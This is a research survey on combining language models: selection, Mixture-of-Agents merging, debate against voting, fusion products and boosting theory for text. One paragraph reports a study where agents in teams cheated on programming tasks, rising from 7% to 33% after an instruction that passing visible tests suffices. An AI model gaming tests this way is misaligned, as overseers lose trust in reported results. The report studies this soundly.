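No learned selector is best on every task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many reward models and judges. The highest-scoring answer was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right on only about 43% of problems, while a single call to a judge reached 46% to 49%.

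In software repair, a selector seems to work better when it has to predict specific results. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to write the test report that a proposed change would produce. Using this model to choose among eight candidates raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier learned checkers reached less than 60%. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), with 16 candidates, a classifier that scored proposed changes raised accuracy from 22.6% for a random pick to 37.1%, about half of the possible gain. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between the accuracy of the selected candidates and coverage with 32 candidates.

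A small labelled trial can help choose a selector and the number of candidates to draw. Iyengar's method samples each trial task several times, usually between 8 and 64, and records which candidates are right and which ones the selector accepts. It then predicts how accurate each division of the budget between generating and checking would be. On new tasks, the accuracy of the divisions it chose was within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, mainly because small budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

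## Letting models read and merge each other's answers

A selector can only return one of the candidates it receives. If three drafts of a report each contain a different useful fact, picking one draft loses two of the facts. The alternative is to give all the drafts to a language model, called the aggregator, and have it write a new answer. The models that write the drafts are called proposers.

### Mixture-of-Agents

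Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the best-known version of this method. It arranges models in layers:

1. Each model in the first layer answers the user's question on its own.
2. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all the answers from the layer before. Its instructions are to combine them into a single better reply, and they warn that some of the answers may be biased or wrong.
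3. Further layers repeat step 2.
4. In the last layer, one aggregator writes the reply that the user sees.

The method needs no training and no access to the models' parameters. The main version used six open-weight models in each of the first two layers and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator, for a total of 13 model calls per question. A lighter version left out the middle layer and used a smaller aggregator.

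Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model and estimates how likely the first reply is to be better. Such judges tend to favour long replies, so the main score adjusts for length. On this score, Mixture-of-Agents reached 65.1% and its lighter version 59.3%. GPT-4o, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time, reached 57.5%, and WizardLM, the strongest of the six proposers, reached 51.3%.

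These scores measure a judge's preferences, not accuracy, and they depend on the adjustment. Without it, the full system scored 59.8%, lower than WizardLM alone at 62.3%. On MT-Bench, another test that GPT-4 grades, the system scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

Most of the gain came from adding a second model's draft. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 43.9% alone and 47.8% when it rewrote a single draft. It scored 58.8% with drafts from two different models, 58.0% with three, and 61.3% with six.

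### What merging can add and lose

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". One draft described its blend of rock, pop and Latin music, another explained that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas of Matchbox Twenty and the guitarist Santana, and a third mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the American charts. The merged reply included all three points. A vote could not have produced it, since no two drafts were the same and none contained everything. However, the judge gave both the merged reply and the third draft a score of 0.99, so by this measure a perfect selector would have done just as well.

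Merging drafts could recover facts that even the best single draft misses. Suppose a good report needs ten facts, and each of three drafts independently includes each fact with probability 0.6. On average, a single draft has six of the facts and the best of the three has 7.3. The probability that at least one draft includes a given fact is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, so the three together contain 9.4 facts on average.

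The drafts will also contain mistakes. If each contains one false claim that the others don't, an aggregator that keeps everything collects three false claims along with its 9.4 facts. An aggregator that keeps only what at least two drafts agree on removes all three but keeps only 6.5 facts, fewer than the best draft has. To get most of the facts without the mistakes, the aggregator has to identify which claims found in only one draft are true.

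Merging can also score above coverage, which is the upper limit for a selector. If every draft is wrong, the aggregator can still succeed, for example by joining the correct first half of one solution to the correct second half of another. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), an aggregator that read the full records of eight attempts scored higher than their coverage on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard research questions. But the aggregator was a stronger model than the one that made the attempts, so it may have solved some questions by itself.

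No theorem guarantees a gain from merging. Let *c* be coverage, *k* the chance that the aggregator gives a right answer when at least one draft is right, and *r* the chance that it does so when all of them are wrong. The final accuracy is

*ck* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

With a coverage of 80%, *k* = 85% and *r* = 5%, this comes to 69%. If the best proposer is right 70% of the time, merging has slightly lowered accuracy. Condorcet's theorem and the analysis of pairwise comparisons both assume an edge and show that repetition increases it. No comparable result puts a lower limit on *k*, because an aggregator may drop a right answer, copy a persuasive wrong one or add a mistake of its own, so *k* has to be measured.

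Those measurements vary widely between aggregators. With the same six proposers, Wang and colleagues' final score ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model wrote the last answer. WizardLM was the best of the six on its own and the best source of drafts, but it reached only 52.9% as the aggregator. *Attention-MoA* (2026), which tests a later variant of the method, reports a range of 78.33% to 91.15%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best aggregator and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst, even though Gemini did well when answering alone.

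The evidence on whether merging beats picking also conflicts. Wang and colleagues had the same Qwen model either merge the six drafts or choose the best one, and merging did significantly better. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that picking with a judge won every time across 42 tasks in seven categories, while merged answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time. Both comparisons depend on how the judges score answers. Picking has an advantage if the model that picks and the model that scores tend to favor the same answers, and merging has an advantage if the scoring rewards completeness.

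### Several models or one

Wang and colleagues concluded that drafts from different models work better than repeated drafts from one. With six drafts, the scores were 61.3% and 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged this conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They gave the same Qwen aggregator six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest proposer. This version, called Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the mixture of six models.

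Li and colleagues suspected that the original comparison had used a weaker model for its repeated drafts, and the original results support this. The 56.7% matches the score that Wang and colleagues list for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the proposer. They list 63.8% for WizardLM, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Li and colleagues then gave mixing a better chance by using three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder for predicting what short programs do (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math for competition mathematics (MATH). They tested 13 mixtures of six drafts each, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator.

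| Test | Best model alone | Best of 13 mixtures | Six drafts from the best model | Same, with that model also merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% (three drafts) |

The single-model version beat every mixture on every test. On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixtures also did worse than one answer from the right specialist. In mathematics, even merging drafts from a single model helped little at best. The specialist could fit only three of its own drafts within its input limit, and merging them scored 0.2 points higher than one answer. Using the weaker general model to merge six of the specialist's drafts scored about a point lower than one answer.

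#### Quality against diversity

Li and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. They made about 70 mixtures per test by varying the models and the temperature, and measured two things for each. Quality was the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. They then fitted the final accuracy as

α × quality + β × diversity + a constant,

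with quality and diversity both measured in standard deviations.

| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Quality and diversity both helped, but quality helped more. On CRUX, a mixture that lost one standard deviation of quality would need 3.2 standard deviations more diversity to compensate. Adding a different model usually raises diversity but lowers quality, unless the new model is about as good as the best one.

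Mixing models won in some cases. Li and colleagues pooled the three tests so that no single model was best at everything. Combining six drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, scored 59.7%, and two of the 13 mixtures beat this by 0.17 and 0.35 points. These two wins could easily be luck, because the margins are small and they were the best of 13 attempts. A system that was given the source test for each question, and used that test's specialist model, scored 62.7%.

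A more useful case involved two models of nearly equal ability on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B at 66.4% and Qwen2-7B at 66.2%. Combining six Llama drafts gave 71.3%, six Qwen drafts 69.0%, and three of each 70.7%. The mixture came close to the better single-model set, which would have been hard to predict from the models' individual scores. In another experiment, the aggregator first worked through 30 Qwen drafts a few at a time. Then adding Llama drafts raised accuracy by about two points, while adding drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about five points weaker on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

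Newer results also favour mixing when the models are similarly accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best of them. The mixed set was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixed set and 0.80 in the repeated samples. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) reports that its method for merging answers from mixed models beat a vote over nine answers from the best single model by 1.8 to 4.3 points at a matched budget. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose the single model with hindsight. Mixing can therefore help, but it requires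 models of similar strength and an aggregator that makes good use of their variety.

### Does debate add anything to a vote?

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. After a few rounds, the system usually takes a vote. If debate beats a single answer, the improvement might come from the discussion or just from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by also taking a vote before any discussion.

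The experiments used five agents, seven tests and three kinds of debate. In the first, all agents read all the answers. In the second, each agent reads only some of them. In the third, a central agent merges the answers in every round. Each kind ran for two, three or five rounds, making nine versions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

| Model | One agent | Vote of five, no discussion | Best of nine debates |
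|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

With Qwen, voting scored 4.9 points higher than a single agent, and the best debate scored 3.1 points lower than voting. With Llama, voting scored 10.4 points higher than a single agent, and the best debate scored 2.5 points lower than voting. The versions with a central agent did worst, and none matched a single agent on average. This is further evidence that a small model can be a poor aggregator.

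With Qwen, the gap between debate and the vote varied widely between tests. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, and the version of debate with the best overall average only 76%. Without that test, the same version would have led the vote by about 0.2 points on average. It did better than the vote on medical and common-sense questions and worse on school mathematics. With Llama, debate lost to the vote on six of the seven tests. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored almost the same. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professional roles, debate beat the vote on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost on school mathematics by 89.0% to 93.7%.

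#### Why discussion might not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has an amount of belief in each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of its total belief. When the agent reads other answers, it adds one unit of belief to an answer each time that answer appears.

Suppose an agent has ten units of belief, six of them in the right answer, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time. On average, three of those are right, which brings its belief to nine units out of 15, or 60% again. A lucky round with five right answers would raise it to 73%, and an unlucky one with a single right answer would lower it to 47%, but the average doesn't move. In general, if an agent has *S* units and a share *p* in the right answer, and reads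 *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected new share is

(*pS* + *pn*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value is always its current value, a martingale.

The result concerns each agent's accuracy, but discussion can still make the agents' vote less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, their vote is right only 60% of the time. People's guesses also become less independent when they see each other's.

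The argument assumes that an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, and that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. The second assumption leaves out what debate is meant to achieve, which is for good arguments to win over more agents than bad ones. The theorem therefore can't show that debate is useless. The better evidence comes from Choi and colleagues' experiments, where the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as it would if they ignored each other's reasons. Arithmetic seems to be an exception, in that debate lowered accuracy. After five rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answers, the vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent.

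If discussion alone doesn't move agents toward right answers, they need something else that does. Choi and colleagues tried one rule that let agents keep any answer matching the previous round's majority, and another that had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved debate considerably, but the best version averaged 76.3%, slightly below Qwen's plain vote. When they fixed each agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy rose to about 82% to 84%. This requires knowing the right answers, as boosting does in training, so the result shows only how much a reliable signal of correctness would help.

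### When each agent has different facts

All the agents in those debates saw the same question, so they had little new information to exchange. Communication matters much more when each agent has information that the others lack. Suppose four agents must choose between two flats, A and B. All four are told the same three advantages of B, and each is told a different advantage of A. Each agent sees three advantages for B and one for A, so all four vote for B, although together they have four advantages for A and three for B. More voters with the same kind of information would make the same mistake.

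Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and human groups often fail at it because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a version for AI agents. Groups of four discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model.

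Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of every other model did so in only 17% to 36% of runs, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents could therefore reason well enough about the evidence but exchanged it poorly. Members of human groups either never mention their private facts or don't press them once the others agree, and Anthropic sees the same pattern in its agents.

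Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, describe a similar loss in merging. In an earlier test of theirs, when a good idea appeared in just one model's answer, it survived the merging roughly one time in four. An aggregator that treats agreement as a sign of truth will discard ideas that only one proposer found, and finding such ideas is often the reason for asking several proposers.

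If all the evidence fits into one model's input, the simplest solution is to put it there. Groups make more sense for work that is too large for one agent. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in code that the separate agents weren't told to search, and on the code that both searched, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw. Each method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 turned up in both searches.

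A group's instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of agents cheated on programming tasks when working alone, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any of each other's code. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

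### Merging systems in use

In 2026 several companies released products that merge models' answers. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, launched Fusion in June. Brian Thomas describes the process in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. A panel of models, each with web search, answers the same request in parallel. A judging model reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only one model found and what every model missed. The model the user called then writes the final answer from this analysis.

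OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that each call for a long, sourced report. A grading model checks each report against about 39 criteria and subtracts points for errors. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel in the table.

| Panel | Average member alone | Best member alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 60.0% | 68.3% |
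| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 59.4% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 58.8% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.4% | 60.3% | 64.7% |

Long reports suit merging because they consist of many separate facts that different drafts can supply. But the results come from the company that sells the product, and they cover a single benchmark. Fable's content filters blocked seven of the tasks, so its scores cover only 93. During early runs, some models came across the grading criteria online, so OpenRouter blocked those pages and started again. Thomas notes that a merged answer often takes two to three times as long as a normal one, and that the benchmark has no long-running tasks, where Fable is strongest.

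Others have built similar systems. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version that records which models took part and lets operators choose which requests go to a panel. TrustedRouter, a rival vendor, reports a DRACO score of 70.6% for its own panel in *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* and publishes the code.

Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* documents presets that apply the idea to an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. At each step, several reference models read the conversation and give advice without using tools. The aggregator reads the advice, which the user doesn't see, and takes the next action. According to the Japanese IT company Classmethod (2026), Nous Research claims a 7.82% gain in quality over Opus 4.8 alone on HermesBench, its internal benchmark. When Classmethod tried the feature, it cost about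 80 times as much as Opus 4.8 alone, enough for the single model to have attempted each task dozens of times.

### Will combined models always lead?

OpenRouter's results prompted a much bolder claim from Andrew Trask, who argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026) that the most capable AI will from now on always be a combination of models. His main reason is that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If a company releases a stronger model, he adds, the combination can include it and improve too. He also expects combinations to be cheaper, because a panel of inexpensive models can replace a costly one. He concedes that a combination takes longer to produce its first words, but argues that the rest of the answer arrives just as fast.

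Every panel in OpenRouter's table beat its average member by six to 14 points, but we can tell little from this about which system leads.

The panels also beat their best members, by 3.7 points for Fable and GPT-5.5. That supports Trask's view for research reports, but the pattern doesn't hold for questions with checkable answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested all 455 three-model panels from a pool of 15 models. On average, a simple vote was ten points less accurate than the panel's best member on a hard test and two points less on an easier one. Trask has weighted or routed combinations in mind. A perfect router, which sends each question to a model that can answer it, would have raised accuracy on the easier test from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best router tested captured only 9% of that gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. A language model used as a router sent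 every question to the model that was best overall.

This is also the weak point in the argument that a network can absorb any new model. Adding a stronger model guarantees that a better answer is available, but the network benefits only if its router or aggregator uses that model when its answer is better. The mistakes of different models also cancel less reliably than Trask suggests, because the strongest models share many of them.

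The case for combining different models is even weaker when the computing budget is the same. Opus 4.8 merged with itself scored 65.5%, 6.7 points more than a single Opus answer. Replacing one of the two Opus drafts with one from GPT-5.5 added only another 2.1 points. About three quarters of the improvement over Opus alone came from writing two drafts and merging them, which any company can do with its own model. Trask himself lists Opus merged with itself among the cheap ways to match Fable, although it is not a network of different models.

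His claim about cost has better support. The panel of three inexpensive models came within a point of Fable's score at half the price, though it relied on Opus 4.8, a leading company's model, to write the final answer. The single models worked under a fixed limit on tool use, and Thomas suggests that Opus would have scored higher with a larger limit. Each panel member presumably gets its own limit, so some of the panel's advantage may come from doing more searches.

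OpenRouter did not publish a score for Fable merged with itself, the comparison most needed to evaluate Trask's claim. If Fable gained as much from a second draft as Opus did, it would score 72.0%, higher than any panel in the table.

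## Defining a weak learner when the output is text

Boosting has the guarantee that merging lacks, but only if the learner beats chance, which on a yes-or-no question means beating a coin flip. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and it could write too many different paragraphs to list. Boosting text therefore requires a new definition of "slightly better than chance" that is strong enough for the guarantee to hold but weak enough for real models to meet.

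### More than two labels

With *k* possible labels, a random guess is right 1/*k* of the time, so the obvious condition for a weak learner is an accuracy above 1/*k* on every weighting of the examples. *Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) uses three items to show that this condition is too weak. Items a, b and c have the labels 1, 2 and 3, and the learner can return only two classifiers. Both label c correctly, but one labels both a and b as 1, and the other labels both as 2. Whatever the weights, one of the two classifiers is right on at least half of the total weight, which is above the required third. But each classifier gives a and b the same label, so any combination of the two does too, and gets at least one of those items wrong.

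An accuracy above 50% on every weighting is enough for boosting, but *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2011) shows that it isn't necessary. Suppose there are four possible labels, five items and five classifiers. Each classifier is right on two items, and two classifiers are right on each item. The other three each give that item a different wrong label. The correct label then wins the vote on every item, with two votes to one for each wrong label, although each classifier is right on only 40% of the items.

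The two examples differ in whether the wrong answers coincide, which also determines whether a plurality vote works. Mukherjee and Schapire's condition accounts for this by having the booster set a penalty, in each round, for every wrong label on every item. A classifier's score falls by the penalty for each wrong label it gives, and rises by the sum of an item's penalties when it labels that item correctly. A uniform random guess scores zero on average. Whatever penalties the booster sets, the weak learner must find a classifier that scores at least a fixed fraction of their total.

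In the three-item example, the booster can set a penalty of 1 for answering 2 on item a, a penalty of 1 for answering 1 on item b, and no penalty for any other mistake. Each classifier gains 1 on one of these items and loses 1 on the other. Both break even, so the learner fails the condition. In the five-item example, for any given wrong label, two classifiers gain the amount of its penalty and one loses it. The average classifier therefore gains a fifth of the total penalties, so at least one classifier gains that much or more, whatever the penalties are. Mukherjee and Schapire proved that a set of classifiers meets this condition exactly when some weighted vote among them labels every training example correctly.

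### Boosting down to a short list

If all we know about a learner is its accuracy, boosting may raise that accuracy only partway to 100%. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of thresholds from earlier work and extends them to cases where some mistakes matter more than others. The table gives the first few thresholds for ordinary accuracy.

| Learner's accuracy on every weighting | Longest list after boosting | Accuracy that boosting can guarantee |
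|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 1 label | as close to 100% as desired |
| Above 33.3%, up to 50% | 2 labels | about 50% |
| Above 25%, up to 33.3% | 3 labels | about 33.3% |
| Above 20%, up to 25% | 4 labels | about 25% |

Suppose a learner is right 40% of the time on every weighting. After enough rounds, the correct label has close to 40% of the votes on every training example. At most two labels can have that large a share, so a program can discard the rest. A random choice between the two is then right half the time, and for some learners no method can do better. The five-item example also starts at 40%, but it reaches 100%. It does so only because its wrong answers are scattered, which accuracy doesn't measure.

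The length of the list depends on the learner's accuracy, not on the number of possible labels. A learner that is right 5% of the time on every weighting yields a list of at most 20, even if there are infinitely many labels. To get from the list to a single answer, Brukhim and colleagues also require that the learner, when given any list containing the correct label, beat a random guess from that list. Their algorithm uses this to shorten the lists until two labels remain, and ordinary boosting is then used to choose between them. This resembles sampling several candidates from a language model and selecting one, except that labelled examples guide both stages.

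#### What counts as chance

When some mistakes are worse than others, a weak learner should be compared with a biased coin instead of a fair one. Suppose that missing an illness costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.25. A coin that says "ill" 80% of the time has an expected cost of 0.2, whether the patient is ill or healthy. According to *Of Dice and Games*, a learner whose cost is always below 0.2 can be boosted to a cost near zero, while a guarantee of 0.2 or more is no better than what the biased coin achieves.

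*Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to learners whose guarantee varies with the data. A learner can be boosted if it never raises a false alarm and the ill patients it misses make up at most half of all patients. So can one that never misses an illness and raises false alarms for at most half of all patients. But a learner that is guaranteed only to meet one of these two conditions each time may be useless, because it could call everyone healthy when at most half of the patients are ill and call everyone ill otherwise.

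Chance here means the best score possible without using the input. A chatbot that gives the same vague reply to every question therefore does no better than chance, even if its score is passable.

### Boosting a distribution

Instead of marking each output right or wrong, one can compare a model's outputs as a whole with real text. A language model gives every possible text a probability. The usual measure of how far these probabilities are from the real ones is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over real texts of

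ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the text's real probability and *q*(*x*) is the model's. It is zero only when the two match. Language models train on next-token loss, the average of −ln(probability) for each token that actually came next. Lowering this loss lowers the KL divergence too.

*Boosted Generative Models* (Grover and Ermon, 2018) studies two ways to add a member to an ensemble of generative models. One of them, additive boosting, takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. For example, if half of all real texts are news and half are recipes, but the ensemble writes news 90% of the time, a new member that writes recipes 90% of the time corrects the balance when each gets half the weight. For a new member to improve the fit, the ratio *h*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) must average at least 1 over real texts, where *h*(*x*) is the probability the new member gives to text *x*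 and *q*(*x*) is the probability the current ensemble gives it. In the example, the average is 0.5 × 0.1/0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9/0.1, or about 4.6. Sampling is easy because a program can pick one member at random and let it write the whole text.

Multiplicative boosting multiplies the ensemble's probability for each text by the new member's score raised to a power that reflects confidence in that member, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To improve the fit, the new member's average log score must be at least as high on real texts as on texts the ensemble generates. The new member doesn't have to generate text itself, so it can be a classifier that tells real texts from generated ones.

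For example, suppose 20% of a model's sentences are ungrammatical, compared with 2% of real ones. A sentence's score is *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is a classifier's estimated probability that the sentence is real. With equal numbers of real and generated sentences, the best classifier based on grammar alone gives ungrammatical sentences a score of 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, and grammatical ones 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. Multiplying the model's probability for each sentence by its score reduces the ungrammatical share to 2%.

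Grover and Ermon tested additive and multiplicative boosting on points drawn from four overlapping clusters, starting from a model that allowed for only two. On a measure where lower is better, two rounds of additive boosting improved the fit from 4.69 to 4.64. Multiplicative boosting reached 4.58 with generative members, within the margin of error of the additive result, and 4.35 with the better type of classifier. But the classifier version got worse with more rounds when every member had equal weight and the weights added up to 1.

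#### Why products are hard to sample

The total in the multiplicative method is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Generating one token at a time is also hard, because the correct probability of the first token depends on how the new member will score everything that might follow. Multiplying the members' probabilities for each next token and rescaling takes little compute, but it generally produces a different distribution over whole texts.

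Another approach is to write drafts with the old model and discard some of them. In the grammar example, keeping every grammatical sentence and 8% of the others gives the right mix, and 82% of the drafted sentences are kept. If the program has to accept or reject whole texts of 20 sentences, it keeps only 1.7% of them. The program can avoid this by checking grammar one sentence at a time, but a flaw in the plot of a story may show only at the end.

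#### A weak classifier is enough

Grover and Ermon showed that a perfect classifier would correct the model in a single round. Cranko and Nock (2018), in *Boosted Density Estimation Remastered*, proved that a weak one is enough if there are more rounds. Their classifier gives each item a score between −1 and 1, after scaling, with positive scores meaning "real". It must average at least *g* on real data and at most −*g* on data from the current model. The KL divergence is then sure to reach a target *D* within

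2 × (starting divergence − *D*)/*g*²

rounds. A classifier that always gives a score of 1 or −1 and is right 55% of the time on both kinds of data has *g* = 0.1. Lowering the divergence from 5 to 1 would take at most 800 rounds. Under a further condition, which roughly stops the model from treating common real items as nearly impossible, the divergence shrinks exponentially.

This gives a usable definition of chance for text. However many texts are possible, each one the classifier sees is either real or generated, so a coin flip is right half the time. The classifier's edge over chance must eventually disappear, because once the model matches the data, the classifier can't tell generated text from real text. Cranko and Nock left open how to sample efficiently from the resulting product.

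### Why a well-trained model leaves no small test

In December 2025, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, used boosting to explain why models trained to predict one token at a time write coherent passages. Their argument begins with a test that can tell a model's text from real text:

1. The test reads the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, which are either the real ones or the model's. It either flags the passage or doesn't. Its advantage, *A*, is how much more often it flags the model's tokens than the real ones.
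2. The booster multiplies the probability of every flagged continuation by exp(−*A*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The new model has a lower next-token loss than the old one.

A grammar test that flags 20% of a model's sentences and 2% of real ones has an advantage of 0.18. Multiplying the probability of each flagged sentence by exp(−0.18), or 0.835, and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the flagged share of the model's output from 20% to 17.3%.

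To see why the loss falls, take a single passage, and let the test flag a share *s* of the model's continuations and *r* of the real ones. The rescaling divides by *Z* = 1 − *s*(1 − exp(−*A*)), and the KL divergence falls by

−ln *Z* − *Ar*.

Since −ln(1 − *u*) ≥ *u* and 1 − exp(−*A*) ≥ *A* − *A*²/2, this is at least *A*(*s* − *r*) − *sA*²/2. Because *s* − *r* is the advantage *A*, and *s* is at most 1, the divergence falls by at least *A*²/2. As in AdaBoost, progress in each round depends on the square of the edge.

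Cao and Vempala proved that, for long documents, the loss per token falls by at least *A*²/(4*k*). The *k* appears because passages starting at neighbouring tokens overlap, so the booster can reweight only about one in *k* of them.

The reweighted model must still produce one token at a time. Cao and Vempala show that a recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory, can do this by going through every possible *k*-token continuation. The new network is only slightly larger than the original but much slower.

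The last step removes the need to find a test. Suppose training has found the network with the lowest possible loss for its size, but some small test has an advantage of 0.1 on passages of ten tokens. Then some slightly larger network must have a loss lower by at least 0.1²/40, or 0.00025. If the best network of that larger size improves the loss by less than this, no such test exists.

Most sizes pass this check. With 50,000 tokens, the loss starts at no more than ln(50,000), or 10.8, and can't fall below zero, so at most about 43,000 increases in size can each lower it by 0.00025. Cao and Vempala's procedure picks a starting size at random from a range ten times that long, so it has at least a 90% chance of success on the first try.

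#### What this means for ordinary training

The theorem implies that minimising next-token loss can remove any flaw that a small test would detect in a short passage, even though nobody runs the test. This gives us a reason to expect grammar and local consistency from a model trained only to predict the next token.

The theorem is about recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee. The bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with the length of the passage. This seems unavoidable in some cases, such as when the training text consists of large numbers followed by their prime factors. A small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but no known method can find them quickly. The definition of advantage also uses the beginnings of real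 documents, so it doesn't directly measure how a model continues a text after making mistakes in it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model's text is true or good, because it only compares that text with the training text. Suppose 5% of the answers to some question in the training text repeat a popular myth. A model that matches the training text will repeat the myth 5% of the time. A model that never repeats it has a higher next-token loss and is easier to detect, because a test that flags the myth has an advantage of five percentage points in absolute value. The guarantee covers correctness only when the training text is correct, as in Cao and Vempala's example of a collection of valid mathematical derivations.

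### What free text lacks

Boosting requires a measurable error, a way to give errors more weight in the next round, and a rule for combining the members' outputs. All three exist for single tokens. Tran-Thien and Nock (2026) use them in *Mentored Decoding* to explain why a large model sometimes writes better when it accepts some tokens from a smaller, faster one. They measure each model's edge by comparing its scores for acceptable next tokens with its scores for the rest. They then give more weight to examples that the model handles badly before measuring the next model's edge. The combination is a weighted geometric mean of the models' token probabilities and requires no further training.

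The guarantee is weak for a pair of models. If their edges are 0.5 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect, it allows the combination to fail on up to 94% of the training examples. The combination also counts as succeeding on an example if the acceptable tokens score higher than the average of the others, so a wrong token may still rank first. Mukherjee and Schapire found the same weakness in requiring only that a weak learner beat a random guess.

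For a complete piece of free text, boosting lacks an error measure and a combining rule. An essay or a plan has no answer key, and many different versions may be equally good. A distinguishing test can measure how far a set of essays departs from a sample, but not whether a particular essay is good. A judging model can estimate that, but its errors then enter the training signal. A program can reweight prompts by repeating the ones that went badly, but this requires a way to identify them.

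Each rule for combining the members' outputs has a problem when the output is text. Voting requires answers that match. Sampling from an average of the members' probabilities over whole essays returns one member's essay unchanged, while a product of those probabilities is hard to sample from. Merging has no guarantee. Systems that train language models in sequence therefore rely on tasks with checkable answers or find substitutes for the missing parts of boosting.

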